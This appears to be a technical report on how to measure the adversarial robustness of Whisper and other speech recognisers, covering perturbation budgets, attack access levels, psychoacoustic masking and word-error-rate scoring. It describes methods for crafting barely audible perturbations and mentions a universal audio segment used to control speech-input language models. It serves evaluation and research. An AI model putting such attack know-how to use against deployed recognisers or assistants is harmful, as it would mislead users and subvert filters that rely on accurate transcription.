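# Measuring how accurately Whisper and other deployed speech recognisers transcribe under imperceptible perturbations

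## Whisper, adversarial perturbations and levels of access

An automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, or recogniser, turns recorded speech into text. Recognisers caption videos, transcribe meetings and pass spoken commands to other software. Nearly all of them now use neural networks, which have a weakness that ordinary test recordings do not expose. Adding a faint, carefully computed signal, called an adversarial perturbation, to a clean recording can make the network output wrong words while a person still hears the original sentence. Measuring this weakness means deciding how strong the perturbation may be, how to search for a harmful one, how much access the search has to the recogniser and how to score the transcripts. Each decision can change the result a great deal.

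Whisper is a family of recognisers that OpenAI first released in September 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained the original models on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that the supervision is "weak" because nobody guaranteed that the transcripts were accurate. Radford and colleagues wanted a recogniser that works with new speakers, microphones and rooms without retraining.

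### From waveform to transcript

A digital recording stores a waveform as a list of numbers, called samples, that track air pressure over time. Whisper's software first converts the file to one channel with 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit integer. According to Mintlify's *load_audio*, a guide to the code, it then divides every sample by 32,768 so that the waveform lies between -1 and 1. Evaluators often state perturbation sizes on this scale, where a change of 0.001 is about 33 of the original integer steps.

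Whisper's network takes exactly 30 seconds of audio (480,000 samples) at a time. The software pads shorter recordings with silence and moves a 30-second window along longer ones.

The software then converts the waveform into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Every 10 milliseconds it takes a 25-millisecond slice, measures the energy in 80 bands whose spacing roughly follows human pitch perception, and takes logarithms. Each slice becomes one column, so thirty seconds of audio produce 3,000 columns. Radford and colleagues also scale the spectrogram to lie between -1 and 1, a range that is easy to confuse with the waveform's. The perturbations in this report alter the waveform directly and the spectrogram only as a result.

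An encoder first halves the number of columns in the spectrogram with two small convolution layers. A stack of Transformer layers, in which every position can use information from every other, then turns the result into a sequence of vectors that represent the speech. The encoder has four Transformer layers in the smallest Whisper model and 32 in the largest.

A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It begins from a short prefix of control tokens. One marks the start, one names the language, one sets the task (transcription, or translation into English), and another can switch timestamps off. If the user does not name a language, a multilingual Whisper model guesses it from the audio, which gives an attacker a second thing to corrupt besides the words. In the notation of *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings*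 (2025), the decoder's prediction for token number i is

pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

where h is the encoder's output, c is the sequence of control and prompt tokens, and y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already written.

A search procedure turns these probabilities into text. Whisper usually uses beam search with five beams. At each step, the software keeps the five most probable partial transcripts and extends them, and at the end it returns the best complete one. For long recordings, Radford and colleagues added a fallback that decodes the window again with some randomness when the text looks too repetitive or too improbable, so two runs on the same file can give different transcripts.

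Because each token depends on the ones before it, one wrong word can cause errors in the rest of the sentence. Errors can also carry over to the next 30-second window, since the software may give the decoder the previous window's transcript as context. Even without an attacker, Radford and colleagues saw Whisper repeat text in loops or produce a transcript unrelated to the audio.

Recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0, which Facebook's researchers introduced in 2020, are trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) and have an encoder but no decoder like Whisper's. The network labels each short frame of audio with a letter or a blank, and a fixed rule merges repeats and drops the blanks, so that "c c blank a a t" becomes "cat". Given the audio, the label of one frame does not depend on the labels of the others. A CTC recogniser therefore cannot use the text it has already produced to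 fill in unclear sound. This can be a drawback as well as an advantage, since Radford and colleagues suspect that Whisper owes part of its robustness to its decoder, which in effect is a language model conditioned on the audio. They did not, however, separate the decoder's contribution from the encoder's.

### Attacks and the word error rate

Let x be a waveform, y its correct transcript and f the recogniser. The evaluator chooses a perturbation δ, a list of numbers as long as x, and runs f on x + δ. A perturbation budget limits the size of δ.

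An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong transcript, gibberish included. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen sentence, which is much harder. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, give a practical example of each. An untargeted attack could carry hateful speech past an automatic filter, and a targeted attack could make the filter flag a harmless recording. For a targeted attack they ask whether the transcript matches the chosen sentence exactly. For an untargeted one they use the standard measure of transcription quality, the word error rate (WER):

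WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words in the smallest set of edits that turns the correct transcript into the recogniser's output, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a speaker says "turn the kitchen light off" and the recogniser returns "now turn the chicken off". The output has one insertion ("now"), one substitution ("chicken") and one deletion ("light"), so the WER is 3/5, or 60%.

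The word error rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words. If it transcribed a five-word command as twelve unrelated words, the rate would be 240%. Decoders do reach such rates when they keep producing invented text.

For a whole test set, evaluators usually add up the edits over all recordings and divide by the total number of words in the correct transcripts, which gives long recordings more weight than short ones. Before counting edits, they clean both the recogniser's transcript and the correct one. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), which compares recognisers under many kinds of disturbance, removes punctuation and capitalisation. Radford and colleagues also treat "you're" and "you are" as the same, and their cleaning cut the measured WER by up to half on several datasets. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if the evaluators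 cleaned the text in the same way.

### Average case and worst case

Whisper's reputation for robustness comes from tests of the average case. Radford and colleagues compared its large-v2 model with a wav2vec 2.0 model that had the same WER, 2.7%, on LibriSpeech, a collection of clearly read audiobooks. Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average over the other English datasets in the comparison, which included meetings, phone calls and accented speech. They also added white noise and recorded pub noise to LibriSpeech at different signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs). SNR is the energy of the speech relative to the noise in decibels, so a higher SNR means quieter noise. Many of the 14 rival models beat Whisper at 40 dB, but all of them did worse than Whisper when pub noise brought the SNR below 10 dB.

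None of this involves an opponent. The noise in such a test is a random draw, and the score describes a typical draw. The worst case is a different quantity:

average-case error = the mean of WER(f(x + δ), y) over random draws of δ

worst-case error = the maximum of WER(f(x + δ), y) over every δ within the budget

A rough calculation shows how much more a chosen perturbation can affect a recogniser than a random one. For a very small perturbation δ, the change in the model's loss (the number that training tries to make small) is close to g · δ, where g is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each sample. A perturbation that points exactly along g raises the loss by the length of g times the length of δ. A random perturbation of equal energy points almost entirely in directions that don't change the loss, so its typical effect is smaller by a factor of √n, where n is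 the number of samples. For ten seconds of Whisper's input, which contain 160,000 samples, the factor is 400. Real networks are not linear, so this figure doesn't predict the ratio for Whisper. But it explains how a recogniser can tolerate loud random noise and still fail under a faint chosen signal, as Olivier and Raj found when they attacked Whisper.

Evaluators can't compute the maximum exactly because the set of allowed perturbations is far too large to search in full. Instead they run an attack, a procedure that searches for the δ that causes the most errors and returns the worst one it finds. If that δ lies within the budget and produces a WER of 50%, the worst-case error is at least 50% and may be much higher. The attack may have stopped too early or settled on a perturbation that is only locally the worst. It may also have missed a worse δ because most attacks maximise the model's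 loss, which is only a smooth proxy for the WER of the text that beam search returns.

Every attack result is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error. A high error rate under attack shows that the recogniser is vulnerable, but a low one may mean either that the recogniser is robust or that the attack was weak. Running several attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each recording tightens the bound. Failed attacks cannot establish an upper bound, which requires a proof covering every perturbation in the budget.

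### What the evaluator can see

How close an attack gets to the true maximum depends heavily on the evaluator's access to the model. An evaluator with the model's weights (white-box access) can compute the gradient directly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack at this level, takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and pulls the perturbation back within the budget whenever it exceeds it.

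Shah and colleagues contrast this with the black-box case, in which the evaluator knows nothing of the model's internals and can only send it inputs. The term covers quite different situations. Some recognisers return scores along with the words, such as the probability of each token. The evaluator can then adjust the perturbation slightly, see whether the scores change, and estimate from many such queries which direction to adjust it in.

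Searching for an adversarial perturbation is much harder when the recogniser returns only the final transcript, because most small changes to the audio leave the text unchanged and so don't show which change to try next. The example responses in OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) contain only the transcript and, for one model, a list of detected languages.

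The evaluator may also be unable to query the target while building the perturbation. The remaining option is to build it on a surrogate, a different model with available weights, and then try it on the target. If it works there too, researchers say the perturbation transfers.

Someone with the weights can also run every attack that needs less access, so losing access can only loosen the lower bound on worst-case error. A failed transcript-only attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed white-box attack that was well built.

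Limiting an attacker to black-box access is artificial for Whisper, because OpenAI's *Whisper* repository offers the code and weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone download, run and modify them. According to the European Open Source AI Index, OpenAI has not disclosed the training code or fully documented the data, but an attack needs neither. The term "black-box attack on Whisper" therefore describes only how someone ran a test. A real attacker has no reason to avoid using the weights, so a low error rate in such a test is not evidence that Whisper is safe in use.

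An attacker's level of access is less clear for a product built on Whisper. NVIDIA, for example, offers a version of the large-v3 model for commercial use. A company that runs such a model may filter the audio first, or choose its own prompts and decoding settings. An attacker would know the weights but would have to guess any filtering, prompts and settings.

### Hosted recognisers and tested versions

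OpenAI is moving its customers off Whisper. As of late 2026, its *Speech to text* guide recommends gpt-transcribe for recorded files and gpt-live-transcribe for live audio. The hosted version of Whisper, whisper-1, is due to shut down on February 26, 2027, together with the gpt-4o-transcribe models, which run on GPT-4o, not Whisper. OpenAI offers the replacements through its API and has not published their weights, so outsiders have only black-box access to them. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports that gpt-transcribe has a WER of 3.31% on a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which places it behind recognisers from ElevenLabs, Google and Mistral.

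Whisper will still be available after whisper-1 closes, because other people already have copies of the weights. In August 2026 the page for one version, OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, showed 7.8 million downloads in a month. Whisper has several generations, and the two attack studies introduced above tested only the older ones. The release dates below come from Mintlify's *Model card* and the European Open Source AI Index.

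| Whisper version | Released | Parameters | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny, base, small, medium | September 2022 | 39 to 769 million | Olivier and Raj; Shah and colleagues |
| large | September 2022 | 1,550 million | Olivier and Raj |
| large-v2 | December 2022 | 1,550 million | Shah and colleagues |
| large-v3 | November 2023 | 1,550 million | neither |
| large-v3-turbo | September 2024 | 809 million | neither |

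Olivier and Raj don't say which version of Whisper large they used, but they first posted their paper in October 2022, before large-v2 existed, so they probably attacked the original version. They also tested the four English-only models.

The later versions differ in ways that could matter under attack. Large-v3 takes 128 frequency bands as input instead of 80, and according to OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3* page, it was trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio plus 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. The turbo version, which OpenAI's software loads by default, keeps only 4 of large-v3's 32 decoder layers. Results for large or large-v2 don't establish turbo's error rate under attack.

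## How perturbation size is limited and whether listeners notice it

Evaluators set a perturbation budget so that an attack cannot succeed by drowning out or replacing the speech. Most also want listeners to notice nothing wrong with the altered recording. But the budget is usually a number calculated from the waveform, and no such number measures what people hear. A high error rate within the budget is therefore evidence about imperceptible perturbations only if listeners do not notice perturbations within that budget.

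### Norms and signal-to-noise ratios

The two common norms depend only on the sizes of the perturbation's samples, δ₁ to δₙ:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

An L-infinity budget of ε (epsilon) lets the attack raise or lower every sample by up to ε. An L2 budget limits the perturbation's total energy, regardless of how that energy is spread across the recording.

The L2 norm grows with the length of the recording, so evaluators usually state it relative to the speech x. Olivier and Raj calculate the SNR as

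SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

Requiring an SNR of at least s dB limits the perturbation's L2 norm to ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−s/20), where x is the original recording, so the limit varies by recording. At 20 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's amplitude and a hundredth of its energy. At 40 dB, it has a hundredth of the amplitude and a ten-thousandth of the energy.

A ten-second speech clip with 160,000 samples and a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.06 has an L2 norm of 0.06 × √160,000 = 24. The RMS level is the square root of the average squared sample. If the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) must be at least 40 dB, the perturbation's L2 norm can be at most 0.24. If the attack spreads that energy evenly over the clip, each sample changes by 0.0006. If it concentrates the energy in a tenth of a second, each sample there changes by 0.006, ten times as much. Both perturbations have an SNR of 40 dB,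 but the second is more likely to sound like a short burst of noise.

The segmental SNR partly solves this problem. It is the average of the SNRs of K short segments:

SNRseg = (1/K) · Σₖ 10 log₁₀(Eₖ(x) / Eₖ(δ))

Here Eₖ is the sum of the squared samples in segment k. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) used 16-millisecond segments to measure attacks on a defended recogniser.

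Suppose half of a recording is a vowel with an RMS level of 0.1, the other half is a near-silent pause at 0.001, and the perturbation has a level of 0.001 throughout. The ordinary SNR is 37 dB because the vowel supplies nearly all the recording's energy. The segmental SNR is 20 dB, the average of 40 dB in the vowel and 0 dB in the pause, where the perturbation is as strong as the recording.

Steady noise is easiest to hear during pauses in speech. The perturbations in *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on fine-tuned recognisers, have about 1/500 of the speech's energy (an SNR of 27 dB). According to the paper, people may still hear them faintly between words.

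### Converting epsilon to decibels

An L-infinity limit has no fixed equivalent in decibels. The simplest conversion assumes that the perturbation sits at its limit, +ε or −ε, on every sample, so that its RMS level is exactly ε. For speech with an RMS level of 0.06, this gives

ε = 0.001: SNR = 20 log₁₀(0.06 / 0.001) ≈ 36 dB

ε = 0.005: SNR = 20 log₁₀(0.06 / 0.005) ≈ 22 dB

Olivier and Raj report much quieter perturbations. Those with ε = 0.005 had an average SNR of 38 dB, about 16 dB above the figure in the example, and those with ε = 0.0015 averaged 49 dB.

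The speech may have been louder than in the example. Doubling the speech level while keeping ε the same adds 6 dB to the signal-to-noise ratio. But louder speech alone would explain 38 dB only if its RMS level were about 0.4. That is implausible for ordinary recordings, because no sample can exceed 1 and the peaks of speech are usually several times its RMS level.

Most of the gap probably comes from samples that stayed well inside the limit. An L-infinity budget restricts only the largest change, so the attack can change many samples by less. For example, random values spread evenly between −ε and ε have an RMS level of ε/√3, which makes the SNR 4.8 dB higher than if every sample were at the limit. For speech at an RMS level of 0.06 to have an SNR of 38 dB, the perturbation's RMS level must be about 0.00076, or 15% of the allowed 0.005. Olivier and Raj give neither the speech level nor the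 share of samples at the limit, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the gap each explains.

How the audio is prepared also changes the conversion from ε to SNR. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) rescales each recording so that its largest sample is 1 before attacking it. If the speech in the example peaked at 0.4, rescaling would raise its level from 0.06 to 0.15, and the SNR for the same perturbation would rise by 8 dB. The same ε is therefore a stricter limit after rescaling.

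Older studies often state ε in the integer steps of a 16-bit recording. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, lists limits of 100 and 400 for earlier attacks. These appear to be 16-bit steps, in which case they equal about 0.003 and 0.012 on the scale from −1 to 1. *WaveGuard* describes a limit of 500, or about 0.015, as "fairly perceptible".

Two perturbations with the same size limit can differ in loudness. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) compares one fixed adversarial signal with uniform random noise at the same L-infinity limit. At a limit of 100, the adversarial signal had a success rate of 65%, far higher than the noise. But an adversarial signal that reaches the limit on every sample has three times the energy of uniform noise, so the two signals may not have been equally audible.

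### Why norms predict audibility poorly

Norms don't account for frequency, but people need much more energy to hear sounds at the low and high ends of their hearing range than in the middle. A 50 Hz tone and a 3,000 Hz tone of the same amplitude and length have nearly the same norms, yet at low volume a person may hear only the 3,000 Hz tone. Norms also don't account for the speech that accompanies the perturbation, and a hiss that is obvious in a pause can be inaudible under a loud vowel.

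Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that the smallest perturbation that fools an image classifier is usually invisible, whereas an audio attack with an L-infinity limit tends to add a little noise throughout the recording.

Two listening studies tested how well such measures agree with listeners' judgements. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a paper about fooling systems that identify speakers, 30 volunteers rated how similar 90 altered clips were to the originals on a scale from 1 to 7. The clips contained Gaussian noise, everyday sounds such as wind or traffic, or changes of pitch and speed. The table gives Spearman correlations, which show how closely each measure's ranking of the clips matches the listeners' ranking. Values near 1 or −1 mean close agreement, and values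 near 0 mean almost none. The correlations for the norms are negative because a larger norm should mean a lower similarity rating. NISQA is a neural network that predicts speech quality.

| Measure | Gaussian noise | Everyday sounds | Pitch and speed | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | −0.93 | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| L-infinity norm | −0.92 | −0.48 | −0.01 | −0.46 |
| SNR | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
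| NISQA | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Both norms ranked the clips with Gaussian noise almost as the listeners did, but ranked clips poorly once they contained different kinds of change. The low SNR figure for Gaussian noise is odd, because the listeners' average ratings in the same study rose steadily with SNR. The volunteers judged whether the speaker sounded the same, which differs slightly from hearing a disturbance, and none of the clips came from an attack on a recogniser.

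Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, ran a much larger test with music. Their 200 volunteers rated 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips, and chose which of two altered versions sounded closer to the original. SNR correlated at only 0.18 with the ratings and 0.26 with the choices. These figures probably understate how well SNR predicts listeners' judgements of added noise, because some of the alterations changed the speed of the music, which misaligns the samples and makes SNR nearly meaningless.

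Together the studies suggest that researchers can use a norm to rank louder and quieter versions of one kind of noise, but not to determine whether two different kinds are equally noticeable. This limits comparisons between attacks, because two methods may have the same SNR while one produces a hiss in every pause and the other adds noise that the speech masks.

Some authors prefer one norm to another on perceptual grounds. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which describes how to protect recordings from voice cloning, cites earlier research in which L2 matched human perception better than other norms. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, argue that norm limits match audibility poorly because people are sensitive to energy, not to the size of individual samples. They therefore require an SNR of at least 20 dB. But an SNR requirement is itself an L2 limit scaled to the speech, so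 it corrects for the recording level but doesn't solve the problems of frequency and timing. The 20 dB minimum is also loose, since it allows 100 times as much perturbation energy as a 40 dB minimum would.

### Hiding perturbations under louder sounds

Psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound, offers a more direct way to limit the perturbation. In a silent room, a tone becomes audible once it exceeds a threshold that depends on its frequency. A louder sound raises the threshold for quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect known as frequency masking. In temporal masking, a loud sound can hide quieter ones that follow it, because hearing takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover, and can also hide a quiet sound just before it. MP3 files are small partly because the encoder discards detail that masking should hide, and an attacker can put a perturbation in the same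 parts of the signal.

Qin and colleagues used frequency masking. They divided the clean speech into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second) and measured the power at each frequency. They then identified maskers, which are peaks that exceed the threshold in quiet and are the strongest sound within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides frequencies roughly as human hearing does. Each masker raises the threshold around its own frequency, with a smaller effect at frequencies further away. They added these effects to the threshold in quiet to get a masking threshold θ(k) for every frequency k in the window.

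If p(k) is the perturbation's power at frequency k in decibels, the attack calculates

masking penalty = the average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation at 35 dB there adds nothing to the penalty, and one at 46 dB adds 6. A perturbation can therefore have a lot of energy and no penalty, as long as louder speech masks all of it.

The attack first searches for a fairly small perturbation, within an L-infinity limit, that makes the recogniser output the chosen sentence. It then drops the limit and minimises a weighted sum of the recogniser's loss and the masking penalty. The weight on the penalty rises while the attack succeeds and falls when it fails. Qin and colleagues needed the first stage because they found it hard to push a large perturbation below the masking threshold and still get the chosen sentence.

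According to *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), people cannot in principle hear a perturbation that stays below the masking threshold everywhere. Qin and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee this, because it penalises crossing the threshold but does not forbid it. The threshold is also an estimate. One window can contain both a loud vowel and the start of a pause, so some energy that the calculation treats as hidden may fall in the quiet part. Loudness also depends on playback volume. Qin and colleagues set the loudest component of the speech to 96 dB, but a listener can turn up the volume and raise faint sounds above the threshold in quiet.

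In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues took their thresholds from MP3 encoding. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model. At each step, their attack shrinks the changes at times and frequencies where the perturbation has little room left below the threshold. The perturbation can exceed the threshold by a set margin, which they varied from 0 to 50 dB.

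The attack worked much better when the perturbation was allowed to exceed the threshold by a large margin. With speech recordings and 500 steps, the average WER against the attacker's chosen sentence, where lower means a more successful attack, was 11% at a margin of 40 dB and 138% at a margin of 0. Some attacks still succeeded without any margin, but far fewer. However, the psychoacoustic model does not predict that a perturbation allowed to exceed the threshold by 40 dB will be inaudible.

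The successful perturbations had average SNRs of 18 to 22 dB with the thresholds and 16 dB without them. Even at 22 dB, they were much stronger relative to the speech than the perturbations Olivier and Raj used on Whisper, which had SNRs of 35 to 49 dB. A listening test would be needed to show whether they were also easier to hear.

### Listening tests of masked perturbations

Schönherr and colleagues first tested whether people could still understand the speech. Twenty-two listeners, none of them native English speakers, typed what they heard through headphones in a soundproof room. Each transcribed nine original sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and nine attacked ones, made with margins of 0, 20 and 40 dB. The listeners' WER was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the attacked sentences. They also heard three perturbations without the speech, and nobody recognised any words in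 them.

This is good evidence that the attack left the words intelligible, but people can understand speech through audible noise. In *SirenAttack* (2019), a study of single spoken words, participants recognised 93.5% of the original clips and 92% of the attacked ones, yet 38.5% of them found the attacked clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy.

In their second test, Schönherr and colleagues measured sound quality with MUSHRA, a standard design in which listeners compare several versions of a recording with the original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and a deliberately poor one, in this case an attack made without hearing thresholds. Thirty people rated nine sets of clips, three each of speech, music and birdsong. The researchers excluded three people who could not reliably identify the unlabelled original or the poor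 version.

The remaining 27 listeners rated the masked attacks significantly higher than the attack without thresholds. They gave the unlabelled original close to 100 in almost every case and normally rated the masked attacks lower. The masked versions often came close to the original and exceeded 80 points in only one of the nine sets, a birdsong recording. Masking made the perturbations less unpleasant, but listeners who could compare the masked versions with the original usually heard a difference.

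Qin and colleagues measured detection more directly. They attacked Lingvo, Google's encoder-decoder recogniser, and made it output the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings. For the listening tests, they picked 100 of these at random and made a second version of each with Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack, which uses an L-infinity limit without masking. They recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them to wear headphones. Each person took one of three tests, completing 20 trials, and could replay the clips. The researchers excluded three people who failed questions with obvious answers.

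| Question to the listener | Control | Masked attack | Attack without masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this single clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% for clean clips | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two clips sounds more natural? (chose the clean one) | 50% expected from guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes) | 85% for the same clip twice | 76% | 24% |

When people heard a clip alone, the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. When they could compare it with the original, they preferred the clean audio 66% of the time. If listeners choose correctly whenever they hear the difference and guess at random otherwise, a score of 66% means that they heard it in 32% of trials. The same reasoning gives about 11% for the third test, where people wrongly reported a difference between identical clips 15% of the time. People who have to choose between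 two clips evidently notice differences that they would not report if asked whether the clips are the same.

Qin and colleagues consider the single-clip test the most realistic, since the victim of an attack would not normally have the original. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid suspicion, but the test does not establish that the attacked and clean recordings sound alike, which is what "imperceptible" means when an evaluator sets a limit on perturbation size. By that stricter standard, their perturbations were faint but sometimes audible to some listeners.

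The other clips in a session also affect whether listeners report noise. Qin and colleagues repeated the tests with much louder perturbations, designed to survive playback in simulated rooms. Listeners reported noise in 6% of the clean clips, down from 19% in the earlier tests, perhaps because the obviously noisy clips had given them a clearer idea of what noise sounded like. They reported it in 83% of the clips with the louder masked perturbations, so making the attack more robust had made it easy to hear despite the masking.

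A later test, reported in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), gave a less favourable result even without that extra requirement. Its 25 listeners, most of them young adults in quiet surroundings, judged 82% of the original clips to be clean, compared with 36% of the attacks with masking and 14% of the baseline attacks. Masking helped again, but in Qin and colleagues' comparable test, listeners heard no noise in 77% of the masked clips. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a listening result for one attack applies to another just because both use masking.

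### Predicted quality scores

Listening tests take time and money, so many studies use software that predicts how people would rate the sound. Two common measures compare the altered recording with the clean one:

- PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) passes both recordings through a model of hearing and predicts the average quality rating that listeners would give. Its scale runs from about −0.5 to 4.5, though some versions go slightly higher.
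- STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) compares how the energy in different frequency bands rises and falls over short stretches of speech. It estimates how well people would understand the words, on a scale from 0 to 1.

DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS are neural networks that predict a recording's mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5, without needing the clean version. DNSMOS was trained on ratings of audio that had passed through noise-removal software. NISQA predicts overall quality and separate aspects of it, such as noisiness and interruptions. UTMOS predicts how natural synthetic speech sounds.

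None of the five measures estimates the chance that a listener would notice a change. STOI in particular can stay close to perfect when noise is plainly present, because the noise doesn't hide the words. When Prescott and colleagues added uniform random noise with ε = 0.005, STOI fell only from 1 to 0.993, while PESQ fell from 4.64 to 2.97. The perturbations in *TransferBreaker* scored 0.97 on STOI and 3.0 on PESQ, and the paper attributes the modest PESQ score mainly to noise in the pauses.

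PESQ is more sensitive to faint noise, but it has no threshold above which a perturbation is inaudible. It also summarises a whole recording in one number, so a brief click may hardly lower the score of a long, otherwise clean clip.

Scores that work without a reference are even further from testing imperceptibility, because they measure how good a recording sounds, and a changed recording can still sound good. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use these scores to limit perturbations because their attack rebuilds the entire waveform from altered speech features, which makes a comparison by norm meaningless. For every attack they tested, they discarded settings for which DNSMOS, NISQA or UTMOS fell below 2.5. Their clean recordings scored 3.07, 3.71 and 3.76, so the rule allows a loss of more than a full point on two of the three scales. The settings they chose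 for their own attack scored 2.95, 3.53 and 3.59, much closer to the clean scores.

Predictors can also fail on sounds unlike those they learned from. In the results above, NISQA's correlation was 0.84 for Gaussian noise but only 0.30 for changes of pitch and speed. The predictors are also neural networks and, like recognisers, are vulnerable to adversarial noise. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes noise of this kind that shifts the scores of one predictor. Further training on adversarial examples cut the shift by more than half but did not remove it. An attack that tried to keep a predicted score high could therefore fool the predictor as well as the recogniser.

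Ratings from real people avoid that problem, but they may not measure whether listeners can hear the perturbation. The 53 participants in *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) gave its attack a mean opinion score between 1.35 and 1.75 points higher than they gave three competing methods. This shows that the new attack sounds better than the others, but not that it is inaudible.

### Budgets in use

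The evidence that listeners don't notice a perturbation is weakest when researchers chose its size limit by convention. Olivier and Raj describe the perturbations they used on Whisper as nearly imperceptible, which may well be true at 40 dB or more, but they ran no listening test.

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) attacks language models that accept audio by playing a short segment before the speech. The paper sets an L-infinity limit of 0.02 on the segment and describes it as effectively undetectable. A segment that reached this limit on every sample would be only 9.5 dB quieter than speech with an RMS level of 0.06, and no speech would overlap the segment to mask it. A listening test is therefore more necessary for this attack than for most.

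The table gives every ε on an amplitude scale from −1 to 1. In listening tests, people usually heard some difference, but with the best masked attack, few noticed it when they heard a clip on its own.

| Budget | Study | Evidence about audibility |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.0015 or 0.005 | Olivier and Raj | No listening test; average SNRs of 49 and 38 dB |
| L2, SNR of 35 or 40 dB | Olivier and Raj | No listening test |
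| L-infinity, ε from 0.0001 to 0.02, after rescaling to a peak of 1 | Prescott and colleagues | PESQ and STOI scores |
| L-infinity, ε of about 0.003 | *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* | Comparison with random noise, which measured recognition errors and not audibility |
| L-infinity, ε of about 0.015 or more | *WaveGuard* | Its own description of the perturbations as perceptible |
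| L-infinity, ε = 0.02, on a segment before the speech | *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* | Its own description of the segment as effectively undetectable |
| SNR of at least 20 dB | Xie and colleagues | An argument that people are sensitive to energy |
| SNR of 27 dB | *TransferBreaker* | PESQ of 3.0 and STOI of 0.97; possibly audible in pauses |
| Masking threshold plus a margin of 0, 20 or 40 dB | Schönherr and colleagues | 27 listeners normally rated the attacks below the original |
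| Masking penalty | Qin and colleagues | Listeners heard noise in 23% of attacked clips and 19% of clean ones, but preferred the clean clip in 66% of pairs |
| Masking | *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* | 25 listeners judged 36% of attacked clips clean, against 82% of originals |
| DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS of at least 2.5 | Liao and colleagues | For their own attack, ten listeners found 86% of pairs indistinguishable |

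## Turning transcription errors into a robustness score

After running an attack within the budget, the evaluator has to turn the resulting transcripts into a score. Most evaluators start from the word error rate (WER), but they differ in how they average it, cap it and compare it with the WER on clean speech. These choices can change the score for the same transcripts by more than ten percentage points.

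### Error rates above 100%

If the recogniser returns nothing for the earlier five-word command "turn the kitchen light off", the transcript has five deletions and a WER of 100%. If it returns "we never saw him at all last week", none of the eight words is correct. The smallest set of edits is then five substitutions and three insertions, so the WER is 8/5, or 160%. Both transcripts lose the whole command, and the extra 60 percentage points come only from the length of the invented text.

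Using projected gradient descent (PGD), Olivier and Raj raised the word error rate (WER) of Whisper's tiny.en model to 100% at ε = 0.0015 and 115% at ε = 0.005. An overall WER of 100% doesn't mean that every word was wrong, because insertions in some recordings can offset correct words in others.

Insertions become a serious problem when Whisper's decoder gets stuck repeating itself, which can happen without an attacker. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested a version of large-v3-turbo that another group had fine-tuned for Malay. The model's WER on 4,694 clips of Malaysian speech was 60.7%, but excluding the roughly 1% of clips in which it repeated a token six or more times in a row lowered the WER to 33.9%.

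Suppose an attack on ten recordings of ten words each causes one error in each of the first nine and makes the recogniser write 300 wrong words for the tenth. The WER is 10% for each of the first nine and 3,000% for the tenth.

| Way of summarising the ten recordings | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean WER | 309% |
| Mean WER, with each recording capped at 100% | 19% |
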